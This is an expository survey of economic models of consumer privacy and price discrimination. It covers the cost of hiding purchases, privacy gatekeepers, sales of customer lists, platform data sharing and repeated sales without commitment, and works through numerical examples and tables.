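In the first period, 0.475 of customers buy, and the seller earns 0.475 × 0.425 = 0.202. Buyers who hide make up 0.325 of all customers and buyers who stay identified make up 0.15, so 68 percent of buyers hide (0.325/0.475).

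In the second period, the identified buyers pay 0.15 × 0.525 = 0.079. The anonymous buyers are the 0.325 who hid and 0.1 first-time buyers with values between 0.425 and 0.525. Together they pay 0.425 × 0.425 = 0.181. The seller's total profit is 0.461.

The average first-period buyer has a value of 0.7625. She gains 0.3375 in the first period and 0.2375 in the second, when she pays 0.525 in total whether or not she hides. Her combined gain of 0.575, multiplied by the 0.475 of customers who buy twice, gives 0.273. New customers in the second period gain 0.05 on average, which adds 0.005. Customers therefore gain 0.278 in total, after paying for hiding.

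The same calculation for other costs gives the following results. When δ is 1, the first price always equals the second price for anonymous customers.

| Cost of hiding | First price and anonymous price | Price to identified customers | Share of buyers who hide | Profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 0.425 | 0.525 | 0.68 | 0.461 | 0.278 |
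| 2/9 (0.222) | 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.25 | 0.444 | 0.321 |
| 2/7 (0.286) | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0 | 0.449 | 0.347 |
| 0.3 or more | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.325 |

### The turning points

**The seller's profit falls as c rises from 0 to 2/9.** At first, raising c increases the total spent on hiding, which the seller ends up bearing. It also pushes the cutoff and the anonymous price further from 0.5, the best single price. The total spent on hiding peaks at 0.036, when c = 1/7. Beyond that, fewer buyers hide and the total falls, but until c reaches 2/9 the seller loses more from the worse prices than it saves on hiding.

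**From 2/9 to 2/7, profit rises a little.** The number of hidden buyers falls quickly over this range and reaches zero at 2/7. As it falls, the seller loses less to the cost of hiding and can aim the anonymous price more closely at customers who haven't bought before.

As the cost of hiding, c, rises from 0 to 2/7, customers do better and none loses. A customer who buys twice pays 1 − c/2 in total, including any cost of hiding. The price to identified customers goes up, but the first price falls by more. Customers who buy only in the second period are also better off, because the anonymous price falls. A customer with a value of 0.9, for example, gains 0.8 when hiding is free, 0.85 when it costs 0.1 and 0.94 when it costs 2/7.

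**As c rises from 2/7 to 0.3, customers lose again.** Nobody hides, but the possibility of hiding still limits the seller. If hiding were impossible, the seller would choose a cutoff of 0.6 and a price gap of 0.3. If c is 0.29, a gap of 0.3 would make some buyers hide, so the seller lowers the first price enough to bring the cutoff down to 0.58. When nobody hides, the anonymous price is half the cutoff, so the gap is then 0.29 and buyers gain nothing by hiding. As c rises towards 0.3, the seller can raise the cutoff and all three prices, so fewer customers buy. Above 0.3, the outcome is the same as if hiding were impossible.

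Customers therefore benefit most from the threat of hiding when the cost of hiding is just high enough that nobody hides. They then gain 0.347, compared with 0.325 in a market where hiding is impossible, while the seller earns 0.449 instead of 0.450.

Customers lose from a higher cost of hiding only over a narrow range of costs, and the range is narrower if people are less patient. When δ is 0.5, it runs from 0.273 to 0.278. Over that range, customers' gain falls from 0.236 to 0.229, which is still above the 0.188 they get when hiding is free.

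The 2008 draft of the paper, which Taylor and Wagman wrote without Conitzer, did not include this last turn. In that draft, customers with evenly spread values gained from every increase in c up to 0.3. The calculation held the share of hidden buyers fixed when the seller chose its first price. In the later working paper, the seller takes into account that a lower first price makes fewer buyers hide, and the second threshold appears. *Online Privacy and Price Discrimination* (Conitzer, Taylor and Wagman, 2010) reports that higher costs benefit customers only up to a point, as does the abstract of the published article, *Hide and Seek*.

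Some of these conclusions don't depend on evenly spread values. Conitzer and colleagues prove under general technical conditions that profit is highest when hiding is free, and that it first falls and later rises as c increases. Under the same conditions, they prove that customers lose as c goes from the first threshold to the second. Their proof that customers gain all the way up to the first threshold covers only evenly spread values. Taylor and Wagman show that patient customers are better off when hiding is impossible than when it is free, for a broader family of distributions with relatively more low-value customers.

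### Wasted effort and fees

The effect of c on total welfare depends on whether someone else receives what the customer gives up. Time spent setting up a new account is lost, while a fee for an anonymous postal box goes to someone else. Conitzer and colleagues consider both cases. With δ equal to 1, total welfare is as follows.

| Cost of hiding | Welfare if the cost is wasted | Welfare if it is a fee |
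|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.1 | 0.739 | 0.772 |
| 2/9 | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| 2/7 | 0.796 | 0.796 |
| 0.3 or more | 0.775 | 0.775 |

If the cost of hiding is a fee, welfare depends only on who gets the product. Between c = 0 and c = 2/7, the seller makes 1 + c/2 sales per customer over the two periods. A higher cost leads some customers to put off their first purchase, but the lower anonymous price brings in more new customers later, so welfare rises until hiding stops.

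If the cost of hiding is wasted, a small increase from zero lowers welfare, because almost all buyers hide and each spends c. Welfare falls until c is about 0.087 and doesn't return to its starting level until c is about 0.174. Customers gain over this range, so the seller bears the whole loss.

In both cases welfare is highest at 2/7, where nobody hides and the seller keeps its prices low to prevent hiding.

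These results complicate the case for making anonymity easier. In 2007 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed online privacy principles that included clearer disclosures and more control for consumers, which Conitzer, Taylor and Wagman interpret as a call to make hiding cheap. In their model, making hiding cheaper helps customers only if it was so expensive that nobody did it. If some people already hide, making it cheaper raises the prices that customers pay overall. They caution that the model leaves out the value people place on privacy itself and the harm from leaks, such as an employer learning about someone's medical records. These concerns may well matter more than the effect on prices.

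### When the seller or a third party sets the cost

Sellers have some control over how hard it is to hide. A shop can provide an obvious way to delete a purchase record or bury the option in a long disclosure. If it can commit to a choice of c before the first purchase, it makes hiding free. Taylor and Wagman point out that by committing to c alone, the seller in effect commits to its prices.

If the seller can't commit in advance to a cost of hiding, it makes hiding prohibitively expensive after the first purchases, because it then wants to know who bought. Letting the seller collect a fee for anonymity doesn't prevent this, since it would raise the fee until hiding saved buyers nothing. Customers expect this and hold back from buying at first, so the seller earns 0.45 instead of the 0.5 it would earn if it could commit. Customers gain 0.25 if the seller can commit and 0.325 if it can't,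 both less than the 0.347 they would gain at the cost of hiding that is best for them.

Conitzer, Taylor and Wagman also introduce a *privacy gatekeeper*, a third party that sells anonymity to customers. Their examples include a bank that issues card numbers valid for a single purchase, a payment service that forwards email from a substitute address, and a hypothetical delivery company that gives its customers one-time codes to use instead of a home address. In the model, the gatekeeper has no running costs and can commit to its fee before the first purchases.

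If the gatekeeper can charge only customers, it sets the fee that brings in the most revenue. For evenly spread values and δ = 1, the fee is 1/7. The gatekeeper collects 0.036, the seller earns 0.452, and customers gain 0.292.

But the seller's profit would rise to 0.5 if hiding were free, so it is willing to pay the gatekeeper up to 0.048 to waive the customers' fee. The gatekeeper earns more from this deal than from charging customers, so it accepts. Customers no longer pay to hide, but their gain falls from 0.292 to 0.25 because the seller raises its prices.

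Conitzer, Taylor and Wagman prove that the gatekeeper prefers such a deal in general. If customers must pay a fee to hide, the seller's profit and the gatekeeper's fees together are always less than the seller's profit when hiding is free. Any fee therefore takes more from the seller than the gatekeeper collects. The proof assumes that the gatekeeper has all the bargaining power, but this affects only how the two divide the gain. Both can do better by making hiding free, as long as they can negotiate that division.

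*Hide and Seek* states the general conclusion more cautiously, saying that letting the seller or a third party control the cost of hiding often hurts consumers. In this model, sellers pay for a free privacy service because it lets them charge more, though it may look like a concession to customers.

### What the results depend on

**The seller can't identify hidden buyers from its stock.** Conitzer and colleagues assume so many customers that no single purchase has a noticeable effect on the stock. If there were only one customer, the seller would find a unit missing with no record of a sale, and would know that she had bought it and hidden. A small shop with a few customers could make a similar inference. With many customers, the seller can still work out how many buyers hid, but it already expects that number in equilibrium, and the count doesn't tell it which customers they were. The results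 also hold with a finite number of customers if the seller can't learn the number of hidden buyers from its inventory, for example because another company runs the warehouse.

**The model assumes that everyone has the same cost of hiding, c.** In practice, some people delete cookies easily, and others don't know how. Conitzer and colleagues state that the main results still hold under certain conditions if c differs between customers, or even if it is related to how much they value the product. Such conditions are needed because, if only customers with low values found hiding easy, the seller would still recognise the customers it most wants to charge more.

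**Buyers of every value hide equally often.** All buyers choose between paying r and paying q + c. In equilibrium they are indifferent between the two, so their incentives don't determine which of them hide. But which buyers hide does affect prices. For example, if all buyers with values just above the cutoff hid, every identified customer would have a higher value than they do, and the seller could charge identified customers more.

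Taylor and Wagman justify equal probabilities with a small change to the model. Suppose the cost of hiding differs slightly from customer to customer, for reasons unrelated to how much they value the product, and each customer learns her own cost only after buying. A buyer then hides only if her cost is below the price gap, so buyers hide at the same rate however much they value the product. As the differences in cost shrink to zero, the result approaches only the equilibrium with equal probabilities. This argument is convincing if the cost depends mostly on luck or habit, but not if wealthy customers both value the product more and find hiding more of a nuisance.

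**The model assumes that the cost of hiding falls in the second period.** But a customer who uses a gift card bought for cash pays that cost when she makes the first purchase, before she benefits from hiding. A first-period cost of c₁ has the same effect as a second-period cost of c₁/δ. If δ is 0.5, a first-period cost of 0.15 is equivalent to a second-period cost of 0.3, which is high enough that no one hides. Impatient customers might therefore hide only if they can do so after the purchase.

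**Customers look ahead when they first buy.** Taylor and Wagman also consider customers who ignore the future in the first period but realise in the second that they can hide. These customers never hold back, so when hiding is free the seller loses information and gains nothing in return. If the seller doesn't discount the future, its profit is 0.5 when hiding is free and rises with c, to 0.571 when nobody hides. A monopolist also gains from a higher cost of privacy in *The Value of Personal Information in Online Markets with Endogenous Privacy*, which studies sellers that can use customers' private information to set prices. The paradox of free hiding therefore arises only if customers would otherwise hold back to avoid revealing their values.

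The model assumes that customers gain nothing from being recognised. In practice, a returning customer may get better support or find what she wants more quickly, and she loses these benefits if she hides. Conitzer and colleagues report a preliminary finding that the basic results still hold when such benefits are included, and over a wider range of costs. They add that a customer might keep two accounts, one for the benefits and another for lower prices.

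**The market lasts two periods.** A buyer has to hide only once, because her second purchase can't affect any later price. In a longer relationship she would have to decide again after each purchase, and one lapse could identify her. New customers would also keep joining the anonymous group, which would change the price the seller wants to charge it. Conitzer and colleagues leave a version with an endless series of overlapping generations to later work.

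## Who gains from hiding when tracking, impatience and awareness vary

In the model of Conitzer, Taylor and Wagman, letting customers hide their purchases for free raises the seller's profit and leaves customers worse off as a group. The model assumes that customers decide whether to hide after they buy, that the seller learns only whether they bought, and that everyone foresees how the seller will use this record. Researchers who change one of these assumptions often reach a different conclusion about hiding.

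### Impatience and privacy settings chosen in advance

People often choose a privacy setting long before they know what they will want to buy. *Surfing Incognito* (Lagerlöf, 2018) adds this timing to the two-period model. Each customer first chooses h, her chance of going unrecognised, at a cost that rises with h. She then finds out whether she is hidden, sees the first price, learns how much she values the product and decides whether to buy.

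A hidden customer never holds back, because the seller can't later link the purchase to her. She buys whenever her value is at least the first price, p. Other customers buy only if their value is above a cutoff k, as before. Hiding therefore adds first-period sales to customers with values between p and k. But it also raises the anonymous price, as in Conitzer and colleagues' model, so fewer low-value customers buy in the second period.

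With evenly spread values and no discounting (δ = 1), Lagerlöf's formulas give the results below, before subtracting the cost of hiding. The gains are averages over all possible values because customers choose h before they know their own value.

| Share hidden | First price and anonymous price | Price to identified customers | Gain if hidden | Gain if not hidden | Profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
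| 0 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.490 | 0.325 | 0.450 | 0.775 |
| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.579 | 0.366 | 0.272 | 0.480 | 0.799 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.750 |

Welfare is highest when about half of all customers are hidden. Lagerlöf proves that some hiding is better for society than none whenever the seller and customers are equally patient, and that hiding by everyone is never best.

Customers don't choose the best amount, because a hider ignores two differences between her own gain and society's. Suppose nobody else hides and δ is 1. Going unrecognised raises a customer's expected gain by 0.165, which has two parts:

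- **Extra purchases now.** If her value is between 0.3 and 0.6, she buys in the first period instead of waiting. This gains her 0.045 on average, but the seller also receives 0.09, so society gains 0.135. Ignoring the seller's share makes her too reluctant to hide.
- **A lower price later.** If her value is above 0.6, she pays 0.3 in the second period instead of 0.6. This gains her 0.12 on average, but the seller loses the same amount, so society gains nothing. Counting this saving makes her too eager to hide.

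Her eagerness outweighs her reluctance, and she also ignores the effect on prices. When more people hide, the anonymous price rises and some low-value customers stop buying. Society loses 0.06 this way for each of the first few customers who hide, which leaves it a net gain of 0.075, less than half of hers.

Lagerlöf proves that customers always hide too much when δ is 1. For example, if going unrecognised with probability h costs a customer h²/10, customers choose an h of 0.48, while 0.26 would be best for society.

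Lagerlöf argues that heavy discounting reverses this, because the second-period saving then counts for little while the seller's revenue from extra first-period sales still counts in full. If the analysis ignores price changes, customers hide too little whenever δ is below 2h/(1 + h²), which is 0.8 when half of them are hidden. With price changes included, Lagerlöf has no general proof but reports numerical examples in which customers hide too little at δ = 0.1 and too much at 0.15 and 0.9.

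The paper's formulas don't seem to support its examples at δ = 0.1. They imply that a customer gains 0.0128 from hiding and society gains 0.0063 if nobody else hides, so her incentive is again about twice as strong as it should be. It is still too strong if many others hide. Impatient customers hardly hold back anyway (the cutoff is only 0.026 above the first price), so hiding adds few early sales. The result that patient customers hide too much is therefore much better supported than its reversal at δ = 0.1.

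The seller may also be less patient than its customers. Lagerlöf shows that if the seller is much less patient and many customers are hidden, it may sell cheaply at first, even to identified customers with values below 0.5. It then charges identified customers 0.5, so those with lower values buy only once.

### Tracking that finds some customers' exact values

A shop that watches browsing or buys data may be able to estimate what a customer would pay before she has bought anything. Belleflamme (2015), in *Monopoly price discrimination and privacy*, studies such a seller in a one-period model developed with Wouter Vergote. With probability t, the seller learns a customer's value and charges her exactly that amount, so she gains nothing from buying. It offers everyone else a single regular price, p. After seeing the regular price, a customer can block the tracking at a cost c.

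Hiding replaces a chance t of gaining nothing with the certainty of gaining v − p. A customer therefore hides if t(v − p) is more than c, which means that her value must be above p + c/t. With evenly spread values, and as long as some customers hide, the seller's profit is

$$p-\left(1-\frac{t}{2}\right)p^2+\frac{c^2}{2t}.$$

This is highest at p = 1/(2 − t). If nobody can hide, the best regular price is 0.5 however good the tracking is. If the seller identifies half of its customers, the possibility of hiding raises the regular price to two thirds:

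| | Hiding impossible | Hiding costs 0.1 | Hiding is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular price | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Customers who hide | none | values above 0.867 | values above 0.667 |
| Profit | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.333 |
| Customers' gain | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| Welfare | 0.438 | 0.376 | 0.389 |

Belleflamme (2015), in *Targeted prices and privacy*, gives two reasons for the increase in the regular price. A higher regular price makes hiding less attractive, so the seller can track more people. Customers who hide also tend to value the product highly, which gives the seller a reason to charge the unidentified group more.

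This affects customers who don't hide. When hiding costs 0.1, for example, a customer with a value of 0.75 finds it too expensive. She still has an even chance of escaping the tracking, but if she does, she pays 0.667 instead of 0.5, so her average gain falls from 0.125 to 0.042.

Even customers who hide can be worse off than if nobody could. If hiding is impossible, a customer with a value of 1 gains 0.25 on average. If she alone could hide for 0.1, she would pay the regular price of 0.5 and gain 0.4. But if everyone can hide at that cost, she pays 0.667 plus the cost of hiding and gains 0.233. Every customer with a value above 0.5 is then worse off than if nobody could hide. If hiding is free, customers with values above 0.833 gain, but the others lose more in total than these customers gain.

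Society also loses from hiding. Belleflamme and Vergote (2018), in *The intricate tale of demand and supply of personal data*, note that personal prices take more money from customers who would have bought anyway, but also let the seller serve people who could not afford the regular price. When the regular price rises, customers with values between 0.5 and 0.667 buy only if the seller identifies them. Vergote (2016), in *Big Data, Targeting, Competition and Privacy*, likewise notes that easy hiding makes some customers pay more and others stop buying.

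In the baseline model, the seller gains from free hiding because it stops customers from holding back. Here the seller doesn't get its information from purchases, so customers have no reason to hold back and hiding only takes information away from the seller.

In *The cost of anonymity*, a master's thesis by Jeuring (2020), the seller can track only people who have already bought from it, so it lowers its first price to build up a database. If it identifies half of the buyers who don't hide, the first price is 0.4. The regular price in the second period is 0.5 if hiding is impossible and 0.667 if hiding is free.

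Customers still don't hold back in this version, because someone who refuses the first price of 0.4 faces a higher regular price later. Free hiding lowers their total gain from 0.243 to 0.236. Jeuring concludes that the seller benefits from hiding, but the seller's profit falls from 0.575 to 0.533 according to the thesis's profit formulas. Both are above the 0.5 the seller would earn without tracking.

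Hiding does less harm when new customers arrive in the second period. The seller has no data on them, so it can't tell them apart from people who hid. If as many arrive as there were customers in the first period, the regular price with free hiding is 0.571 instead of 0.667.

### Customers who underestimate the price of anonymity

Customers who hide before seeing the anonymous price have to guess it. *Consumers' Privacy Choices in the Era of Big Data* (Dengler and Prüfer, 2018) studies customers who can think only a limited number of steps ahead. The seller knows the most each customer would pay and charges her that amount unless she pays to use an anonymous sales channel. It sets the anonymous price after customers have chosen a channel, and it always thinks one step further than they do.

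Suppose anonymity costs 0.1 and customers expect an anonymous price of 0.5. Those with values above 0.6 pay for anonymity. The seller realises that every anonymous customer has a value above 0.6, so it charges 0.6. Customers can't recover what they spent on anonymity, so they all buy, paying 0.7 in total. Those with values below 0.7 lose overall, while those with higher values still do better than they would by paying their full value.

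If customers think one step further, they expect a price of 0.6. Only those with values above 0.7 then pay for anonymity, so the seller charges 0.7. Each further step raises the price by another 0.1. Once customers expect 0.9, nobody finds anonymity worth paying for.

In this model, customers use anonymity only because they don't fully foresee the seller's response. Dengler and Prüfer cite experimental evidence that people typically think one or two steps ahead, so some would still use the anonymous channel. In the baseline model, customers hide even when they think ahead perfectly, because the anonymous group also contains low-value customers who refused to buy. Those low-value customers give the seller a reason to keep the anonymous price down, whereas everyone in Dengler and Prüfer's anonymous channel has paid to be there.

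### Selling the customer list

A seller can also profit from its customer records by selling them. Taylor (2004), in *Consumer privacy and the market for customer information*, compares a market in which customer information stays confidential with one in which a firm can sell its customer list to another firm that uses it to set prices. Taylor finds that the effect on welfare depends critically on whether customers anticipate the sale and on how strongly demand responds to price.

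A simple example shows why both matter. Suppose two sellers offer products that don't compete and cost nothing to make. Half of the customers value each product at $10, and the other half value each at $6. All customers visit the first seller and then the second. If purchases stay confidential, both sellers charge $6 and everyone buys both products.

**Customers don't foresee the sale of the list.** The first seller can raise its price to $10, so that only high-value customers buy. The second seller can then use the list to charge those buyers $10 and everyone else $6. This raises its revenue from $6 to $8 per customer, so it would pay up to $2 per customer for the list. The first seller now earns $5 per customer from its own product and up to $2 from the list, compared with $6 before. Without the list sale, $10 would be too high a price, but it is worth charging because it reveals which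 customers have high values. Together the sellers gain $1 per customer, but welfare falls by $3 per customer because low-value customers no longer buy the first product.

**Customers foresee the sale.** A high-value customer now knows that refusing the first product will save her $4 on the second, so she won't pay more than $6 for the first. At $6 everyone buys, so the seller learns nothing from the list.

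The first seller can lose from being able to sell the list. Suppose the lower value is $4 instead of $6. With confidentiality, both sellers charge $10 and earn $5 per customer. If customers foresee the sale of the list, the first seller does best by charging $4 and earns $4 per customer. At any higher price, too many high-value customers refuse in the hope of a discount from the second seller, and the list again adds nothing to the second seller's revenue. The first seller would therefore prefer a law against selling lists. High-value customers would prefer that such sales stay legal, because they then get the first product for $4.

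The effect of selling the customer list on welfare depends on demand as well as on whether customers foresee the sale. With values of $10 and $4, an unforeseen sale raises welfare by $2 per customer, because the list leads the second seller to offer its product for $4 to low-value customers, who bought nothing under confidentiality. With values of $10 and $6, an unforeseen sale lowers welfare.

Dengler and Prüfer report a similar conclusion from Taylor's paper. A seller that can't commit benefits from stricter privacy rules if customers look ahead, but may oppose them if customers don't.

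### A platform that shares data among its merchants

*Revealing Transactions Data to Third Parties* (Baye and Sappington, 2019) models an online marketplace that decides whether its merchants can see one another's sales. The merchants sell different products, so they don't compete (later sections cover hiding from rivals). Each customer visits two merchants in turn and values both products equally. The merchants know whether she is myopic or strategic, but not whether her value is high or low.

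Suppose again that half of the customers value each product at $10 and the other half at $6. The first merchant's product costs $3 to make, and the second's costs nothing. If the platform keeps purchases private, the first merchant charges $10, because that earns an average profit of $3.50 per customer, compared with $3 at a price of $6. The second merchant charges $6. A high-value customer therefore gains nothing from the first merchant and $4 from the second.

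Sharing the data changes her total gain in opposite directions depending on whether she looks ahead:

| | Data private | Data shared, myopic customer | Data shared, strategic customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First merchant's price | $10 | $10 | $6 |
| Second merchant's price to a high-value customer | $6 | $10 | $6 |
| High-value customer's gain | $4 | $0 | $8 |

The myopic customer buys at $10 and reveals her value, so the second merchant raises its price. A strategic customer would refuse $10 to avoid that increase, so the first merchant has to lower its price to $6 to sell to her. Low-value customers buy at that price too, so the second merchant learns nothing from the sale and also charges $6. If all customers are strategic, sharing raises welfare by $1.50 per customer, because low-value customers now get the first product.

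A strategic customer doesn't always gain. Suppose the first purchase is twice as large and each unit costs $5 to make. The first merchant then charges $8 per unit and sells only to high-value customers. These customers gain $4 from the first purchase but pay the second merchant $10, so their total gain is the same as with privacy. Sharing only moves profit from the first merchant to the second.

Baye and Sappington show that, in general, strategic customers do best when the platform shares all the data and myopic customers do best when it shares none. Sharing everything maximises both the platform's earnings and total welfare, but it does not protect myopic customers.

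Consent rules don't remove the conflict. Baye and Sappington find that requiring explicit consent before sharing can hurt strategic customers. Removing names from the shared data generally hurts them too, because a refusal can no longer show the next merchant that their value is low.

An unexpected leak differs from announced sharing because customers don't anticipate it. If the platform promises privacy and hackers then expose the records, even strategic customers will already have bought from the first merchant at $10. In the example, the second merchant then raises its price from $6 to $10, and every high-value customer loses $4.

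### When a seller prefers to keep information private

Giacomo Calzolari and Alessandro Pavan ask in *On the Optimality of Privacy in Sequential Contracting* (2006) when a seller would choose to tell the next seller nothing, even if it could charge for the information. They assume that the customer foresees what the first seller will disclose. Full privacy is the first seller's best policy if three conditions hold:

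1. The first seller has no stake of its own in how much the customer buys from the second.
2. Customers who value the first product highly also tend to value the second highly.
3. What the customer buys from the first seller doesn't affect how much she wants the second seller's product.

Under these conditions, a customer who reveals a high value to the first seller expects to pay more to the second, so the first seller has to compensate her with a lower price. The discount costs the first seller at least as much as it could earn from the information. The list sale with values of $10 and $4 meets all three conditions, and the first seller in that example earns less if it can't promise confidentiality.

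If one of the conditions fails, the first seller may prefer to disclose. For example, someone who pays a lot for a large family car may have little interest in a sports car. A record of the first purchase could then get her a lower price on the sports car, so she would welcome disclosure. A seller that earns a commission on the next seller's sales may also want to share information that increases those sales. Dengler and Prüfer report that the first seller may even disclose its list for free, and that disclosure can leave everyone better off. Baye and Sappington's platform has an interest in all its merchants' sales, which helps explain why it shares data that a single merchant would rather keep private.

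The table compares hiding or confidentiality with a market in which the seller can use or share all its data. For shared records, "hider" means a high-value customer whose purchases stay private.

| Assumption | Hider | Other customers | Seller | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, δ = 1, everyone can hide for free | Loses on average | Lose or unaffected | Gains | Loses |
| Hiding chosen in advance, δ = 1, half are hidden | Gains | Lose | Gains | Gains, before the cost of hiding |
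| Hiding chosen in advance, δ = 0.1, a few are hidden | Gains | Lose | Gains | Gains slightly, before the cost of hiding |
| Seller identifies half of all values, hiding is free | Gains only if her value is above 0.833 | Lose or unaffected | Loses | Loses |
| Seller identifies half of all values, hiding costs 0.1 | Loses | Lose or unaffected | Loses | Loses |
| List sale not foreseen, values $10 and $6 | Gains | Unaffected | Loses | Gains |
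| List sale foreseen, values $10 and $4 | Loses | Unaffected | Gains | Loses |
| Platform data, myopic customers, one unit each | Gains | Unaffected | Second merchant loses | Unaffected |
| Platform data, strategic customers, one unit each | Loses | Unaffected | First merchant gains | Loses |
| Calzolari and Pavan's three conditions | Gains or loses | Gain or lose | First seller gains | Gains or loses |

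## Many rounds without commitment: why the seller may stop learning

In the two-period model, a customer who holds back gives up one purchase to get one discount. In a longer relationship, holding back once can get her a discount in every later round, so she has more reason to hide a high value. If customers are patient and the relationship is long, the seller may find it unprofitable to charge any price that would reveal something about their values.

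### Two possible values

Suppose a customer's value is either low, L, or high, H, and stays the same in every round. The seller posts a new price each round and can't commit to later ones. The seller wants to open with a price p above L that only a high-value customer accepts. If she accepts, the seller knows her value and charges her H from then on, so she gains nothing in later rounds. If she refuses, the seller concludes that her value is L and charges her L from then on.

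Accepting gains her H − p once. Refusing gains her H − L in every later round. She accepts only if

$$H-p\;\ge\;(H-L)(\delta+\delta^2+\dots).$$

Because p is above L, the left side is smaller than H − L, so she accepts only if δ + δ² + … is below 1. If the relationship never ends, this sum equals δ/(1 − δ), which reaches 1 when δ is one half. When δ is one half or higher, no price above L can make high-value customers reveal themselves.

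For example, if H is $10 and L is $4, the highest price that works is $6 when δ is 0.4 and $4 when δ is 0.5. When δ is 0.9, refusing is worth $54 to a high-value customer, so the seller would have to pay her $44 to accept. Low-value customers would take the $44 too and then never buy again, so the seller would learn nothing.

If the relationship has a known last round, the sum has fewer terms. With δ at 0.9 and one round still to come, the sum is 0.9, and a high-value customer accepts any price up to $4.60. With two rounds still to come, the sum is 1.71, and she refuses any price above $4. The seller can therefore learn her value only when there is at most one round left in which to use it.

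### The lowest price in almost every round

Hart and Tirole analyse a customer with two possible values in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, and Klaus Schmidt extended the analysis in 1993 to any discrete set of values. According to the summary of both papers in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (Devanur, Peres and Sivan, 2014), when the number of rounds is fixed, the seller in every equilibrium sets the price at the customer's lowest possible value in all but the last few rounds. The number of exceptions does not grow with the length of the relationship.

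How much this costs the seller depends on the lowest value. If half the customers value the product at $10 and half at $4, the seller earns $4 per round instead of the $5 it could earn by committing to a price of $10. If values run down to zero, the loss is almost total. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a seller that can commit earns n/4 over n rounds without discounting, while according to Devanur and colleagues, a seller that can't commit earns an amount that doesn't grow with n.

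With more than two rounds, the cutoff pattern of the two-period model no longer holds. Suppose there are three rounds, no discounting and a first-round cutoff k. A customer at the cutoff who buys in the first round gains nothing later. If she refuses, the seller faces only customers with values below k and charges her 0.3k and then 0.6k, so she gains 1.1k. To make her buy in the first round, the seller would need a price of −0.1k. But customers don't all refuse a small positive price either. If they did, the later prices would be 0.3 and 0.6, and someone with a value of 0.65 would gain 0.55 by accepting a first price of 0.1 but only 0.4 by waiting. Devanur and colleagues prove that no equilibrium with such cutoffs exists unless someone randomises.

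The seller does much better if it can promise never to raise the price after a purchase. In the two-period model, this guarantee does not raise revenue. With three rounds, it lets the customer at the cutoff keep her first price throughout. At a price of 0.63k, her gain from buying, 3(k − p), equals the 1.1k she would gain by waiting. The seller does best with an opening price of 0.41 and earns 0.62 over the three rounds, compared with 0.75 under full commitment. Devanur and colleagues show that revenue over n rounds under the guarantee grows roughly with the square root of n/2. Over 200 rounds, it is about a fifth of the full-commitment revenue of 50.

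They point out that telephone and internet companies offer such guarantees in one- and two-year contracts. A promise never to lower the price would be worth more to the seller but harder to keep, because both sides gain from a price cut after the buyer refuses an offer.

In an endless relationship, the guarantee makes each first purchase resemble the sale of a durable good, since the buyer keeps her price forever. The seller then has Coase's problem, as customers wait for the price to fall. Devanur and colleagues find that the seller could still earn at least 69 percent of its full-commitment revenue if it always charged the same fraction of the highest value the customer might still have. But they impose this pricing rule on the seller, and imposing the rule is itself a form of commitment.

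### The equilibrium without learning

Without any guarantee, an endless relationship has an equilibrium in which the seller never learns anything. Patel and colleagues call it the no-learning equilibrium and credit it to Devanur, Peres and Sivan. In every round, the seller sets the price at the lowest value a customer could have, and every customer buys. If that lowest value is zero, the seller gives the product away forever.

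Suppose customers' values lie between 0 and 1 and the seller tries a positive price. In this equilibrium every customer refuses, and the seller goes back to a price of zero. If a customer accepted, the seller would conclude that her value was 1 and charge her 1 from then on. Bayes' rule permits this belief because the seller expected nobody to accept.

A customer with value v who accepts p therefore gains v − p once. If she refuses, she gets the product for free in every later round, which is worth vδ/(1 − δ). This is at least v when δ is at least one half, so she refuses any positive price, and the seller gains nothing by charging one.

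Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Repeated Sales with Multiple Strategic Buyers*, show that almost any other level of revenue is also possible in equilibrium. They argue for the outcome with zero revenue because, for continuously spread values, it alone survives three further requirements:

1. Customers follow cutoffs, so that a higher value never makes a customer less likely to buy.
2. The past affects behaviour only through what the seller currently believes about the customer.
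3. The seller never charges a price outside the range of values that it still considers possible.

The third requirement makes sense in a single round, where a seller that knew a customer's value was at least 0.5 would be foolish to charge her 0.3. In an endless relationship, however, a customer is more willing to reveal her value if she expects to pay less than that value afterward, and the requirement rules out that expectation.

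The seller does better when several customers compete for one unit per round and it has to charge them all the same price. It can then earn a constant fraction of its full-commitment revenue. Immorlica and colleagues explain that a common price limits how far the seller can use one customer's purchase against her. Customers then buy more readily, and the seller learns from their choices. Free hiding helps the seller in Conitzer, Taylor and Wagman's model for a similar reason, since it also limits what the seller can do with a purchase record.

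### The curse of knowledge

Keeping records can also hurt a seller that keeps learning. Laussel and colleagues model a seller with many customers who stay in the market forever. The only thing the seller records about each customer is when they first bought, and it can change its prices at the start of each period. It offers newcomers an introductory price and afterwards charges the same price to everyone who first bought in the same period.

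When values are evenly spread, the seller attracts the customers with the highest values first. If δ is 0.2, customers with values above 0.55 buy in the first period at 0.48 and pay 0.55 from then on. In the second period, the introductory price falls to 0.26, and everyone with a value above 0.30 joins. The group that has never bought keeps shrinking until almost everyone is a customer.

As in the two-period model, the seller earns the same profit as it would without records if it charged the successive cutoffs, here 0.55, 0.30, 0.17 and so on. Without records, the best price in every period is 0.5, so the records reduce profit, by 5 percent when δ is 0.2 and by 15 percent when δ is 0.5.

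Shorter periods bring δ closer to 1, and Laussel and colleagues conclude that profit then keeps falling and disappears in the limit. Their evidence for this limit is weaker than their evidence for the loss at low δ. When δ is 0.7, their formulas imply a cutoff of 0.70 and a first price of −0.25, so the seller pays people to join. A customer with a value of 0.65 is supposed to wait, which gains her 0.83, but she would gain 0.90 by taking the payment at once and never buying again. Laussel and colleagues check that customers above the cutoff don't want to wait, but not whether those below it would rather join early and leave. Once δ is above one half, some of them would. The same problem arises in the two-value example, where a payment large enough to persuade high-value customers also attracts low-value ones.

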